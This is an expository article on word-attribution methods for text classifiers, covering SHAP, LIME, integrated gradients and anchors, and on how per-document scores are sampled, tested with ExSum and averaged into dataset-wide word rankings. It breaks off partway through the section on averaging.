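# Instance-level and task-level explanations of text classifiers: averaging word attributions over a dataset

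## Word attribution scores and the two scopes of explanation

A text classifier is a program that assigns a document one label from a fixed list, usually with a probability for every label. Examples include spam filters and systems that sort reviews into positive and negative or flag hateful posts for a moderator. Older classifiers mostly used features that people could recognise, such as word counts, each with its own weight. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) links the growth of explanation research to the neural networks that followed, which convert text into long vectors of numbers whose dimensions have no plain meaning.

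BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is still widely used in this research. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called an embedding. A stack of layers then adjusts each vector based on the others. For classification, a last layer turns one summary vector into a raw score for each label, and a standard formula converts these scores into probabilities. This process doesn't produce a weight for each word that a person could look up.

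Attribution methods try to explain a classifier's prediction after it has been made. An attribution score measures how much one word in one document pushed the classifier towards a given label. A positive score means that the word raised the classifier's score for that label, and a negative score means that it lowered it.

### One sentence, scored word by word

An invented sentiment classifier gives the sentence "The film was not bad" a 0.70 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.10 without "not", 0.40 without "bad", and 0.50 without either word. The other three words make no difference.

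The simplest way to score a word is to delete it and record the change in probability. This method, called occlusion, gives "not" a score of +0.60 and "bad" +0.30. The scores add up to 0.90, but the two words together raised the probability by only 0.20, from 0.50 to 0.70. Occlusion counts the effect of the phrase "not bad" twice, once for each word.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which avoids the double counting by using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts with no words and adds them one at a time. Adding "not" before "bad" lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.40, while adding it after "bad" raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.70. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders, so "not" gets (−0.10 + 0.60)/2 = +0.25 and "bad" gets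 (−0.40 + 0.30)/2 = −0.05. These two scores, with 0 for each of "the", "film" and "was", are the full explanation of the sentence. They add up to +0.20, the difference between the probability with no words (0.50) and with the whole sentence (0.70).

In general, for a document with a set $N$ of $n$ words, word $i$ gets

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

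where $f(S)$ is the classifier's output when only the words in $S$ are present, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those words come before $i$. The sum runs over every subset of the other words. For five words that is manageable. For twenty it already takes about a million runs of the classifier, so in practice SHAP programs estimate the values from a sample.

### LIME, gradients and anchors

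LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) a year before SHAP, is designed to work on any classifier without access to its internals. It makes many copies of the document, deletes random words from each, and runs the classifier on them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Each word's coefficient in that model is its score. LIME also caps the number of words in the explanation, so most words in a long document get no score.

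The weighting can change even the sign of a word's score. If LIME used each of the 32 possible copies of the toy sentence once, with equal weights, the fitted coefficients would be the same as the Shapley values, +0.25 and −0.05. If a copy's weight instead halved with every deleted word, they would be +0.37 and +0.07, and "bad" would change from evidence against the label to evidence for it. Lundberg and Lee pointed out that LIME's designers had picked their weighting by rule of thumb, and they derived the one weighting under which the regression always returns Shapley values. That version is called KernelSHAP. Because LIME's copies are random, two runs on the same document can also give noticeably different scores, a known problem listed in *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025).

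Gradient methods require access to the network, but they don't require copies of the document with words removed. A word's gradient measures how fast the output changes when each number in the word's embedding changes slightly. The method that needs the least computation uses the length (norm) of this gradient vector as the word's score. One backward pass through the network is enough to score the whole document.

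The norm can miss a word that mattered, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-line example of how. Let the output rise in step with the input $x$ until $x = 1$ and stay flat at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although raising the input from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline $x'$, which for text can be an embedding of all zeros, and collects gradients along the straight line from there to the real input:

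$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output. For text, users sum the values across the dimensions of a word's embedding to get one score per word. An approximation takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

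The choice of baseline can shift all of one input's credit to another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets ½, but with a baseline of (1, 0), the first gets nothing and the second gets everything. Neither result is wrong, because each explains the change in output from a different baseline.

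Anchors give no score of this kind. An anchor is a rule, such as "these words are present", under which the prediction stays the same with a high probability, set by the user, when the rest of the document is altered. For a single word, the method only tests whether that word is an anchor. In the toy sentence, suppose each altered copy keeps or drops each remaining word with equal probability. The prediction stays "positive" in every copy that contains both "not" and "bad". If only one of the two words is required, it stays "positive" in half of the copies. The pair is therefore an anchor, but neither word is an anchor alone.

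| Method | What a word gets | Signed? | What the values in one document add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Coefficient in a fitted linear model | Yes | Only roughly the output |
| SHAP | Average change over all orders of adding words | Yes | Output minus the output with no words known |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients collected along a line from a baseline | Yes | Output minus the output at the baseline |
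| Gradient norm | Length of the gradient | No, size only | Nothing in particular |
| Anchors | Yes or no | No | Nothing in particular |

A gradient norm has no sign and can be equally large for a word that supports the label "hate" and for one that counts against it, so a reviewer cannot use the norm to tell them apart.

These methods date from 2018 or earlier and are still the ones in use. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, call SHAP and LIME the most common choices for text and similar inputs but find their results hard to read, partly because many small positive scores can outweigh one large negative score. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) describes integrated gradients as widely used and warns that SHAP requires a lot of computation on long texts. In a comparison on text classification, *Integrating attention into explanation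 frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found that SHAP-type methods performed best, followed by gradient methods. Raw attention weights, the numbers with which a network like BERT mixes its word vectors, did clearly worse.

The methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They think much of this disagreement comes from differing assumptions about what it means for a word to be absent, and they want authors to report those assumptions along with the scores. Researchers test separately whether the scores are faithful to the classifier, by deleting highly ranked words.

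Each of the scores above also applies to a single word. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object in *CafGa* that this loses any meaning that spans several words. For example, the −0.05 for "bad" in "not bad" is arithmetically correct, but a reader who saw only that number would learn little about how the classifier handles the phrase.

### Words, occurrences and target labels

For a second sentence, "The film was bad", the same invented classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.10, and the Shapley value of "bad" is −0.40, compared with −0.05 in the first sentence. The word is a single item in the vocabulary, but it occurs once in each document, and each occurrence has its own score. A statement like "the classifier treats 'bad' as negative" therefore needs a rule for reducing many scores to one.

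The original form of LIME blurs the distinction slightly because it records only whether a word is present in the document. A word that appears three times in one review therefore gets one score for all three appearances.

An attribution score also needs a target label, and it measures how far the word pushes the classifier towards that label. The target can be fixed for the whole dataset. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, did this for a classifier with the labels "hate" and "non-hate". They masked a word, used a language model to vary the words around it, and averaged the change in the gap between the classifier's raw scores for the two labels. In their work, a positive attribution score always means a push towards "hate".

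The other option is to use the label the classifier predicted for the document. *XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022), an open-source tool for debugging text classifiers, does this. The choice of target can change a score's sign. With the target fixed at "positive", the two occurrences of "bad" score −0.05 and −0.40. With the predicted label as the target, they score −0.05 and +0.40, because the classifier labels the second sentence "negative" and "bad" pushed it toward that label. A reader who doesn't know the target can therefore get the direction of a word's influence backwards.

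### One document or the whole dataset

An instance-level explanation is the set of attribution scores for one document and one prediction. A task-level explanation describes the classifier's behaviour over a whole dataset, here usually as a ranked list of words. Researchers more often call the two "local" and "global". These senses of "instance" and "task" come from Lee and colleagues, whose tool offers both views. The instance view shows one training document with its influential words highlighted. The task view lists words by average score, and users can click any word to see all the documents that contain it.

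The methods in the table above produce only instance-level explanations. The same holds for newer variants. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang et al., 2025) tabulates explanation methods for language models by scope, and all six attribution methods in its table explain individual predictions. Getting a task-level explanation from attribution scores requires a further step, an aggregation formula that combines the scores of all of a word's occurrences into one number.

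Other methods also describe a whole classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing the user a small set of explained documents, chosen to be representative and to overlap little. SAGE, which Sarpong and Commey discuss as a borderline case, applies the Shapley formula to the classifier's overall error to measure how much of its performance depends on each feature. A SAGE value differs in meaning from an average of attribution scores, because a word can strongly influence many predictions without making them more accurate.

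Ribeiro and colleagues warned that features that matter across a dataset may not matter in a particular document, and vice versa. Saha and colleagues expect an explanation of a model's overall behaviour to hold for all or most inputs. A ranked list of words meets that standard only loosely, because a high rank for "bad" doesn't show in which sentences the word affected the prediction.

### Shortcuts and the reviewer's question

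Someone reviewing a classifier reads these explanations mainly to find out whether it relies on words it should not. Such a word is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the available data but is not a proper reason for the label. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who apply the term to decision rules, explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* why ordinary testing misses the problem. If the test documents come from the same source as the training documents, the shortcut works on them too, so high accuracy does not show whether the classifier uses the shortcut or the intended rule.

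Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", a word from the message headers that has nothing to do with either topic. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were labeled "Atheism".

Group names in hate-speech detection are harder to judge. Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. They give two examples of texts containing the word "black" that the classifier labelled as hate: a post disparaging Black people in South Africa and a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic conflict in Africa. They also collected 12,500 *Times* articles that contained group names such as "muslim" and "homosexual" and assumed these were free of hate speech. The classifier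 flagged about 22% of them as hate.

A classifier can rely on the same cue even when it predicts the right label. Lee and colleagues illustrate their tool with a post that calls all Muslims terrorists and demands their deportation. The classifier correctly predicts "hate", but the word "muslims" gets a high score, whereas a reviewer would want the prediction to depend on the accusation and the demand. Because the prediction is correct, a list of the classifier's errors would not include this post.

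People have to judge whether a word "should not" count, and for group names the answer depends on context. Kennedy and colleagues found that removing the names from the text reduced false alarms but made the classifier worse at finding real hate speech. Whether the classifier relies on the word is a matter of fact, but word counts alone are not enough to establish it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for surface patterns associated with particular labels, had a language model remove each pattern while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the prediction changed. In one task, the classifier had to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Pairing "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second raised the odds of the associated label tenfold in the data, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa, a later model of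 the same design, used this pattern.

The results were different for identity terms. In a large collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, Ravuru and Srivastava found ten such patterns, six of which contained words for demographic groups. Editing them out lowered the toxicity predicted by both models for all ten, but many edits removed several patterns at once, so the effect of any single one may be smaller than it looks. BERT's average accuracy on these comments was 92.6%. Accuracy on the worst combination of identity and label was 59% for BERT and 56% for RoBERTa, even though RoBERTa had avoided several of the shortcuts in the sentence-pair task.

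## What can be inferred from reading single explanations

A reviewer who suspects that a classifier relies on a shortcut usually starts by reading a few instance-level explanations. Each one describes how the classifier handled one document, but the reviewer wants to know how it handles the rest.

### The explained document

A reader can draw a wrong conclusion from the scores even about the explained document. Deleting "bad" from "The film was not bad" makes the prediction less positive, although the word's Shapley value of −0.05 suggests the opposite. A Shapley value is an average, so it can differ from the effect of any particular edit.

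In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on what users can infer from the scores of a family of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Among models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, two can have identical scores but respond in opposite ways when one feature changes. For example, one output may rise while the other falls. Without further assumptions, a user who sees only the scores therefore has no guarantee of predicting the response better than by random guessing. The proof assumes features that vary continuously, and the experiments used tables and images, not text. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the response more directly by repeatedly changing the feature and rerunning the model. With text, this means deleting or replacing the word and looking at the new prediction.

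The evidence on LIME is more reassuring for simple classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that could use at most ten words in any document, so they knew which words an explanation should find. LIME found more than 90% of them on average. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) derived the values that LIME's scores approach as the number of altered copies grows. One of their test classifiers returned 1 if a review contained "food", or both "about" and "everything". LIME gave these three words high scores and gave all other words scores near zero.

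They also studied linear classifiers that use TF-IDF values. A word's TF-IDF value is higher the more often the word occurs in the document and the fewer documents contain it. If the classifier gives word $j$ the coefficient $\lambda_j$, and $\phi_j$ is the word's TF-IDF value in the document, LIME's score is approximately

$$\beta_j\approx 1.36\,\lambda_j\,\phi_j$$

Suppose a word has a coefficient of 2. It scores about 1.36 in a short review where its TF-IDF value is 0.5, and about 0.27 in a long review where the value is 0.1. The classifier applies the same coefficient in both reviews, but a reader comparing the two explanations might think it treats the word differently in each.

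LIME's weighting can flip the sign of a word's score, as in the toy sentence. In one experiment, Mardaoui and Garreau found that "came" had a negative score when the weighting strongly favoured copies close to the original, and a positive score at the default setting. Because LIME only deletes words, an explanation covers only words that appear in the document.

### From one document to the next

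A correct explanation of one document can mislead a reader about the next. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) used LIME to explain a sentiment classifier built from an LSTM, a neural network that reads text word by word. The word "not" had a positive score in a sentence containing "not bad", but a reader would be wrong to expect the same in a sentence containing "not good". A list of scores doesn't show which other documents it applies to, a problem Ribeiro et al. call unclear coverage.

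An anchor does have a defined scope, since the pair "not" and "bad" covers only sentences that contain both words. Its probability, at least 0.95 here, is estimated on copies of the sentence in which the method replaces the other words with similar ones, so someone still has to check how well the rule holds on real reviews.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, asked what an explanation adds to the prediction. Their test takes all the models that a user considers possible, keeps those that make the observed prediction, and then keeps only those that also produce the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step rules out some pattern of predictions on other, randomly drawn examples. SHAP explanations are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and so are Anchors unless the prediction holds for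 every input the anchor covers. Both become informative if the user knows that the tree has a limited depth.

The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, which is surprising because people often average SHAP values to learn about a whole model. But the results only concern what can be inferred with certainty. A thousand explanations can make a conclusion very probable without proving it, and Günther and colleagues leave that case to future research. They also restrict their results to tabular data. Their proof for SHAP relies on two random rows almost never sharing an exact value, whereas documents often share words. They still consider explanations a useful heuristic for exploring data and debugging.

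Explanations are harder to check for an outsider who doesn't trust them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, considered an auditor who sees only examples, predictions and explanations. To check whether an explanation fits the classifier's behaviour around one example, the auditor needs several other examples from the same small neighbourhood. With many features, the neighbourhoods become so small that the auditor may need an extremely large number of examples. Their analysis covers LIME, anchors and gradients but not Shapley values. A reviewer who can run the classifier on edited texts avoids this difficulty. The worst-case results in *XAudit* (2022) are also pessimistic, but in its experiments explanations of every type considerably reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed.

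### How many explanations a reviewer has to read

A general claim based on a few explanations is therefore an estimate from a sample, and ordinary sampling arithmetic applies. If a pattern occurs in a share $p$ of the documents, the probability that $n$ randomly chosen documents all lack it is

$$P(\text{miss})=(1-p)^n$$

If a pattern occurs in 1% of documents, a reviewer who reads the explanations of 30 randomly chosen documents has a probability of $0.99^{30}\approx 0.74$ of missing it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 299 explanations.

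| Share of documents with the pattern | Chance of missing it in 10 | Chance of missing it in 30 | Explanations needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 299 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.21 | 59 |
| 12% | 0.28 | 0.02 | 24 |

Real patterns occur at both ends of this range. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023) examines a BERT classifier for toxic Wikipedia comments. Just over 1% of the test comments began with "redirect talk:", and these formed a dense group of non-toxic comments. At least 12% of the film reviews in an IMDB dataset contained a numerical rating such as "3 out of 10", which reveals the label.

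These numbers are the best case, because a pattern in the text may not show up in the explanation. When Ebert and colleagues grouped the film reviews by their highest-scoring words, about half of the reviews with ratings ended up outside the group dominated by numbers, mostly because their top five words included at most one digit. If the pattern shows up in the explanations for only half of the 12%, the chance of missing it in 30 explanations rises from 0.02 to 0.16. A reviewer may also need to see a pattern several times before recognising it. If it takes three times, the reviewer must read about 630 explanations to have a 95% chance of recognising a 1% pattern.

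Suppose a reviewer reads the explanations of ten random documents containing "not", and the word has a high score in all ten. At 95% confidence, the word could still score high in as few as 74% of all documents that contain it. If the reviewer had read only one explanation, and the word scored high in it, the share could be as low as 5%.

A reviewer who suspects that a classifier relies on a particular word can search for documents that contain it, so a rare word is as easy to study as a common one. Reviewers need to read large numbers of explanations only to find shortcuts that nobody has thought of yet.

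### Choosing documents with submodular pick

Random choice also wastes effort on documents with similar explanations. The small set of explained documents that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing to users comes from a procedure called submodular pick. It first runs LIME on every document and puts the results in a matrix $W$, with one row per document and one column per word. Each entry $W_{ij}$ is the size of word $j$'s score in document $i$, without its sign. The procedure then gives every word an importance weight $I_j$, which for text is the square root of the column's sum. The value of a set of documents $V$ is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of its explanations:

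$$c(V,W,I)=\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\exists\, i\in V: W_{ij}>0\bigr]\,I_j$$

Finding the best set of a given size is computationally infeasible for large collections, so the procedure is greedy. At each step it adds the document that most increases the set's value, until the set has as many documents as the reviewer is willing to read. The name comes from submodularity, which means that a document adds less the more the set already covers. This property guarantees that the greedy set has at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

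In the following invented example, every word in an explanation has a score of size 1. A word that appears in two explanations then has an importance of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, and "stars", which appears in only one, has an importance of 1.

| Review | Words in its explanation | Value if chosen first | Added value after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | terrible, boring, plot | 4.24 | – |
| B | terrible, boring | 2.83 | 0 |
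| C | plot, 10 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| D | 10, stars | 2.41 | 2.41 |

The procedure picks A and then D, although D had the lowest value at the start. Together they cover all five words, and B would have added nothing.

Submodular pick relies on a dataset-wide ranking of words, though it is often presented as an alternative to one. It chooses documents using the weights $I_j$, which already rank all the words. It also counts a word as covered after a single appearance. If the reviewer has seen "not" in "not bad", a document with "not good" adds nothing to the coverage score for "not", even though the word has the opposite effect there.

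In the original evaluation, which used simulated users, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to sets of book and DVD reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other. In the test data it appeared in 10% of both, so a classifier that relied on it would do worse there. They trained pairs of classifiers that were almost equally accurate on the validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on the test data. The simulated user read some explanations, distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in them, and chose the classifier with fewer predictions that depended on those features. Over 800 runs, the user chose the better classifier more often when submodular pick selected the LIME explanations than when they were selected at random, especially when the user saw only a few documents.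 Submodular pick also beat random selection in experiments with crowd workers.

This doesn't settle whether the procedure finds rare shortcuts. If the two classes are equally large, each artificial feature occurs in about 15% of the reviews, so ten random reviews have a 0.80 probability of including a given feature. In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) also object that the evaluation compared the procedure only with random choice and never tested the importance weights. They find it unclear how well the chosen documents represent the classifier as a whole.

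### Testing a generalisation with ExSum

Reviewers usually draw informal conclusions, such as "positive words get high scores", no matter how they choose the documents. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022), short for "explanation summary", turns such conclusions into rules that a program can check on a whole dataset.

A rule has two parts. The applicability function $a(u)$ is 1 if the rule covers occurrence $u$ and 0 if it doesn't. It can depend on the word, the rest of the document or the label. The behaviour function $b(u)$ gives the range in which the rule places the attribution score $e(u)$. This range can be fixed, or it can depend on the scores of other words in the same document. Three measures then describe the rule:

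$$\text{coverage}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[a(U)\bigr]$$

$$\text{validity}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{e(U)\in b(U)\}\;\big|\;a(U)=1\bigr]$$

$$\text{sharpness}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[1-P_E\bigl(b(U)\setminus\{e(U)\}\bigr)\;\big|\;a(U)=1\bigr]$$

Here $U$ is a random occurrence, chosen by drawing a document and then one of its words. Coverage is the share of occurrences to which the rule applies, and validity is the share of those whose scores fall in the stated range. $P_E$ is the probability that a random score from the whole dataset falls in a given range. Sharpness is therefore high when the range is narrow or unusual. The formula leaves out the occurrence's own score so that a rule doesn't lose sharpness just because that exact value, such as zero, is very common.

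Validity means little without sharpness, since a rule that allows every possible score is always valid. If the same range were applied to random words, its validity would be roughly one minus the sharpness, which serves as a baseline.

The main example uses a RoBERTa classifier for the sentiment of film-review sentences. The SHAP scores are rescaled so that the largest absolute value is 1. In one sentence, "memorable" scored 0.48 and "for" scored −0.02. A reader might conclude that strongly positive words get high scores and that the classifier ignores function words.

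Zhou and colleagues wrote the first half of this conclusion as the rule that any word rated more positive than "memorable" in the dataset scores between 0.48 and 1. The rule covers 1.6% of occurrences and is valid for only 3.1% of them. Its sharpness is 99.8%, so a random word would score that high only 0.2% of the time. The reader was right that positive words are more likely to score high, but greatly overestimated how high they usually score. Reaching 90.4% validity requires widening the range to between −0.01 and 1, which lowers the sharpness to 28.6%, so about 71% of random words would also fit.

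The other half of the conclusion holds somewhat more often. 64% of stop words such as "the" and "of" score between −0.05 and 0.05, so more than a third have a noticeable effect. Their scores lean positive. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the way SHAP measures a word's effect by removing it, because the classifier rates the resulting ungrammatical sentences as more negative.

They also measured how much reading more sentences helps. They selected 1, 10 or 30 sentences, either at random or with submodular pick, and derived rules from them by simulating different kinds of reader. One starts with a belief, such as "stop words score near zero", and adjusts it to fit the sentences. Another takes the range of scores seen for a whole group of words, leaving out the extreme 5% at each end. A third keeps a separate range for every word. The table gives the validity of the rules on 1,910 other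 sentences, averaged over five draws when the selection was random.

| Basis of the rule | 1 sentence (random / pick) | 10 sentences (random / pick) | 30 sentences (random / pick) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, positive words | 63% / 72% | 71% / 61% | 66% / 64% |
| Belief, stop words | 58% / 45% | 56% / 47% | 57% / 50% |
| Observed range, positive words | 45% / 63% | 75% / 78% | 82% / 88% |
| Observed range, stop words | 73% / 63% | 84% / 72% | 86% / 82% |
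| Separate range for each word | 41% / 51% | 68% / 66% | 78% / 73% |

Reading more explanations helped when the rules were based on the observed scores, but hardly at all when they started from a belief. Submodular pick did worse than random choice for stop words, because a set chosen for variety contains too few of these common words. The best figure in the table is 88%, but that rule has a sharpness of 17%, so a random score would fit it about 83% of the time. Giving each word its own range produced more than 500 rules after 30 random sentences, and similar words got very different ranges.

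Zhou and colleagues then used 300 sentences to write a better set of nine rules by hand. When two rules covered the same occurrence, the one with higher priority applied. Together, the rules covered every word and were valid for 89.4% of occurrences in the other sentences, compared with a baseline of about 74%. The clearest pattern was for strongly negative adjectives, where a predicted score between −1 and −0.06 was valid for about 92% of them, with a sharpness of 83.5%. Scores for positive words were much less predictable.

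Writing such a set of rules took about three hours, and someone first has to think of the relevant features of words. ExSum checks only whether a claim about the scores holds across the dataset, so if the scores misrepresent the classifier, a perfectly valid rule will too.

### What single explanations keep

Some questions are about a single document. A moderator handling an appeal against a post's removal, for example, needs to know why the classifier flagged that post, which an average over thousands of others doesn't show. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a prediction and trusting a model. To test trust in predictions, they declared a random quarter of all features untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. Simulated users identified the trustworthy predictions more accurately with LIME's explanations than with those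 of the three other methods tested, for every classifier and both sets of reviews.

A single document can also refute a general claim, though it can't establish one. For example, a developer's claim that the classifier never reacts to group names is false if replacing a group name changes the prediction for even one post.

The other advantage is that single explanations show words in context. A reader who sees the scores marked in the text can tell that "not" stands before "bad" and can use this to come up with a rule about the pair. Context also matters in the second task that Zhou and colleagues studied, in which a BERT classifier decided whether two questions mean the same thing and LIME supplied the scores. A word's role in this task depends on whether the other question contains it too, so one rule stated that a word shared by both questions has nearly the same score in each. When the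 classifier predicted "not a paraphrase", the two scores were within 0.07 of each other in about 91% of cases. When it predicted "paraphrase", the margin had to be 0.18 for the rule to hold about as often. For words without a match in the other question, Zhou and colleagues found a usable range of scores only when the prediction was "not a paraphrase".

A list with one number per word cannot express a rule like this. Zhou and colleagues compared their eleven rules for this task with a simpler summary that gave each word a range around its average score. Both had a sharpness of about 29%. On some 40,000 question pairs not used to write the rules, the eleven rules covered every occurrence and were valid for 90.0% of them. The simpler summary used more than 2,000 ranges, covered 82.3% of occurrences and was valid for 84.4% of those.

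## How scores are averaged into one ranked list of words

A reviewer who reads explanations one at a time sees only a sample, but a program can score the words in every document of a dataset and reduce the scores to one number per word. To produce a ranked list, someone chooses the documents, scores every token in them, joins the tokens into words and decides which label the scores refer to. The program then averages each word's scores and sorts the words by their averages. Every step involves a choice that can change a word's rank, and researchers choose differently.

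### Choosing the documents

Lee and colleagues build XMD's list from the training data, which suits a debugging tool because XMD later retrains the classifier on the same examples. Wong, Bulathwela and Cukurova (2025), in *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP*, used test data. They trained BERT to classify what students said while solving a problem together. They argue that scores from the training data can mislead if the classifier has overfitted, meaning that it has learned details of the training documents that don't carry over to new ones.

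Training data are still useful to a reviewer who wants to find everything the classifier has learned, including memorised details. Test data better indicate how the classifier will handle new documents, but test sets are usually smaller. One of Wong and colleagues' classifiers recognised emotional states, and only 8 of its 306 test utterances expressed a positive one, so the word list for the positive state is based on very few examples.

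Some researchers average only over documents that the classifier labelled correctly, while XMD's list covers every example that contains the word. Keeping only correct predictions reduces noise but also removes all false alarms. In Kennedy and colleagues' experiment, this filter would have removed every *New York Times* article that the classifier flagged as hate.

Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, analyzed correct and incorrect predictions separately for two classifiers that label news sentences as biased or unbiased. In one, bias-detector, scores were larger on average in wrongly flagged sentences than in rightly flagged ones. But the word "illegal" had an average score of 0.35 in rightly flagged sentences and 0.14 in wrongly flagged ones. A list based on correct predictions would show only the 0.35, so a reviewer would not learn that the word also contributes to false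 alarms.

Sampling also affects the average. Ghosh took up to 100 sentences from each of three groups: those correctly flagged as biased, those wrongly flagged (false alarms) and those correctly passed as unbiased. For bias-detector this gave 237 sentences, including all 37 false alarms. The classifier's accuracy, precision and recall imply a test set of 1,000 sentences, so false alarms made up 3.7% of the test set but 15.6% of the sample. Their words therefore count about four times as much as they would in an average over the whole test set. The sample leaves out the 111 biased sentences that the classifier missed, although they are three quarters of its errors. Ghosh also gives 15.6% as the false positive rate, but 37 false alarms among the 441 unbiased test sentences is a rate of 8.4%.

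### Scoring tokens and joining them into words

The next step works with any method that gives each token a number. Lee and colleagues use gradient methods, while Wong and colleagues and Ghosh use SHAP. On long documents, the SHAP software saves computation by treating stretches of text as single units. The documentation page for SHAP's *text plot* includes a review in which 82 consecutive tokens have one joint score of 1.306. To build a word list, the software divides this score equally among the tokens, giving each about 0.016. As a result, "insightful", "pathetic" and "the", which all appear in the passage, get the same small positive score. This matters less for short texts, because scoring their tokens separately takes less computation.

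BERT and similar models split rare words into pieces, so the pieces' scores have to be combined into one score for the word. Ghosh adds them up, which leaves the total for the document unchanged. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) does the same for a classifier that detects unsafe prompts to language models. Another option is to take the highest score among the pieces. If a word's two pieces score +0.4 and −0.3, the sum is +0.1 and the maximum is +0.4. Taking the maximum biases word scores towards positive values, especially for words with many pieces.

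Wong and colleagues left the pieces of each word separate, so their list for the neutral emotional state contains "wal" in 14th place, with an average of −0.25, and "ao" in 20th place, with −0.18. Both come from "walao", a Singaporean expression of surprise. If the two pieces occur in no other word, adding their averages gives −0.43 and puts "walao" in eighth place.

Mistakes in joining can also create words that don't exist. Ghosh had to repair strings such as "dmnboasted", and "boasted" then became one of the top words for bias-detector.

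### The target label and the scale of the scores

XMD computes attributions for the predicted label, while Ghosh always uses "biased". Wong and colleagues instead made a separate list for every label. Their classifier of emotional states had three labels, and "huh" averaged −0.77 for "neutral" and +0.78 for "negative". The probabilities of all labels add up to 1, so a word that raises the probability of one label must lower the combined probability of the others by the same amount. This makes some of the lists redundant. All 20 top words for "neutral" have negative averages, and 18 of them are also in the top 20 for "negative", with positive averages. With only two labels, the lists would be identical except for opposite signs.

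Raw scores also differ in scale from one document to the next. SHAP and integrated gradients divide up the whole change in the output, so there is more to divide when the classifier is confident. One remedy is to normalise the scores within each document, for example by dividing each token's score $s_i$ by the length of the vector of all the scores in the document (the L2 norm):

$$\tilde s_i=\frac{s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j s_j^2}}$$

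Suppose "boring" scores 0.3 in two reviews. In the first, the only other word with a score has 0.4, so the norm is 0.5 and the normalised score of "boring" is 0.6. In the second, nine words including "boring" score 0.3 each, so the norm is 0.9 and the normalised score of "boring" is 0.33. The word had the same effect on the output in both reviews, but it made up a larger share of the total score in the first.

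Normalising prevents a few documents with very large scores from dominating the average. But it also gives a document in which the words barely changed the output as much weight as one in which they changed it a lot. Ghosh averages the raw values, which are easier to interpret. For example, an average of 0.35 for "illegal" means the word accounts for 35 percentage points of the probability of "biased".

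### Averaging and sorting

XMD's rule is the simplest. A word's importance is the mean of its scores over the examples that contain it:

$$I(w)=\frac{1}{|D_w|}\sum_{d\in D_w}\phi_w^{p_d}(d)$$

Here $D_w$ is the set of training examples that contain word $w$, $p_d$ is the label the classifier predicted for example $d$, and $\phi_w^{p_d}(d)$ is the word's score in $d$ towards that label. XMD lists the words from highest to lowest $I(w)$.

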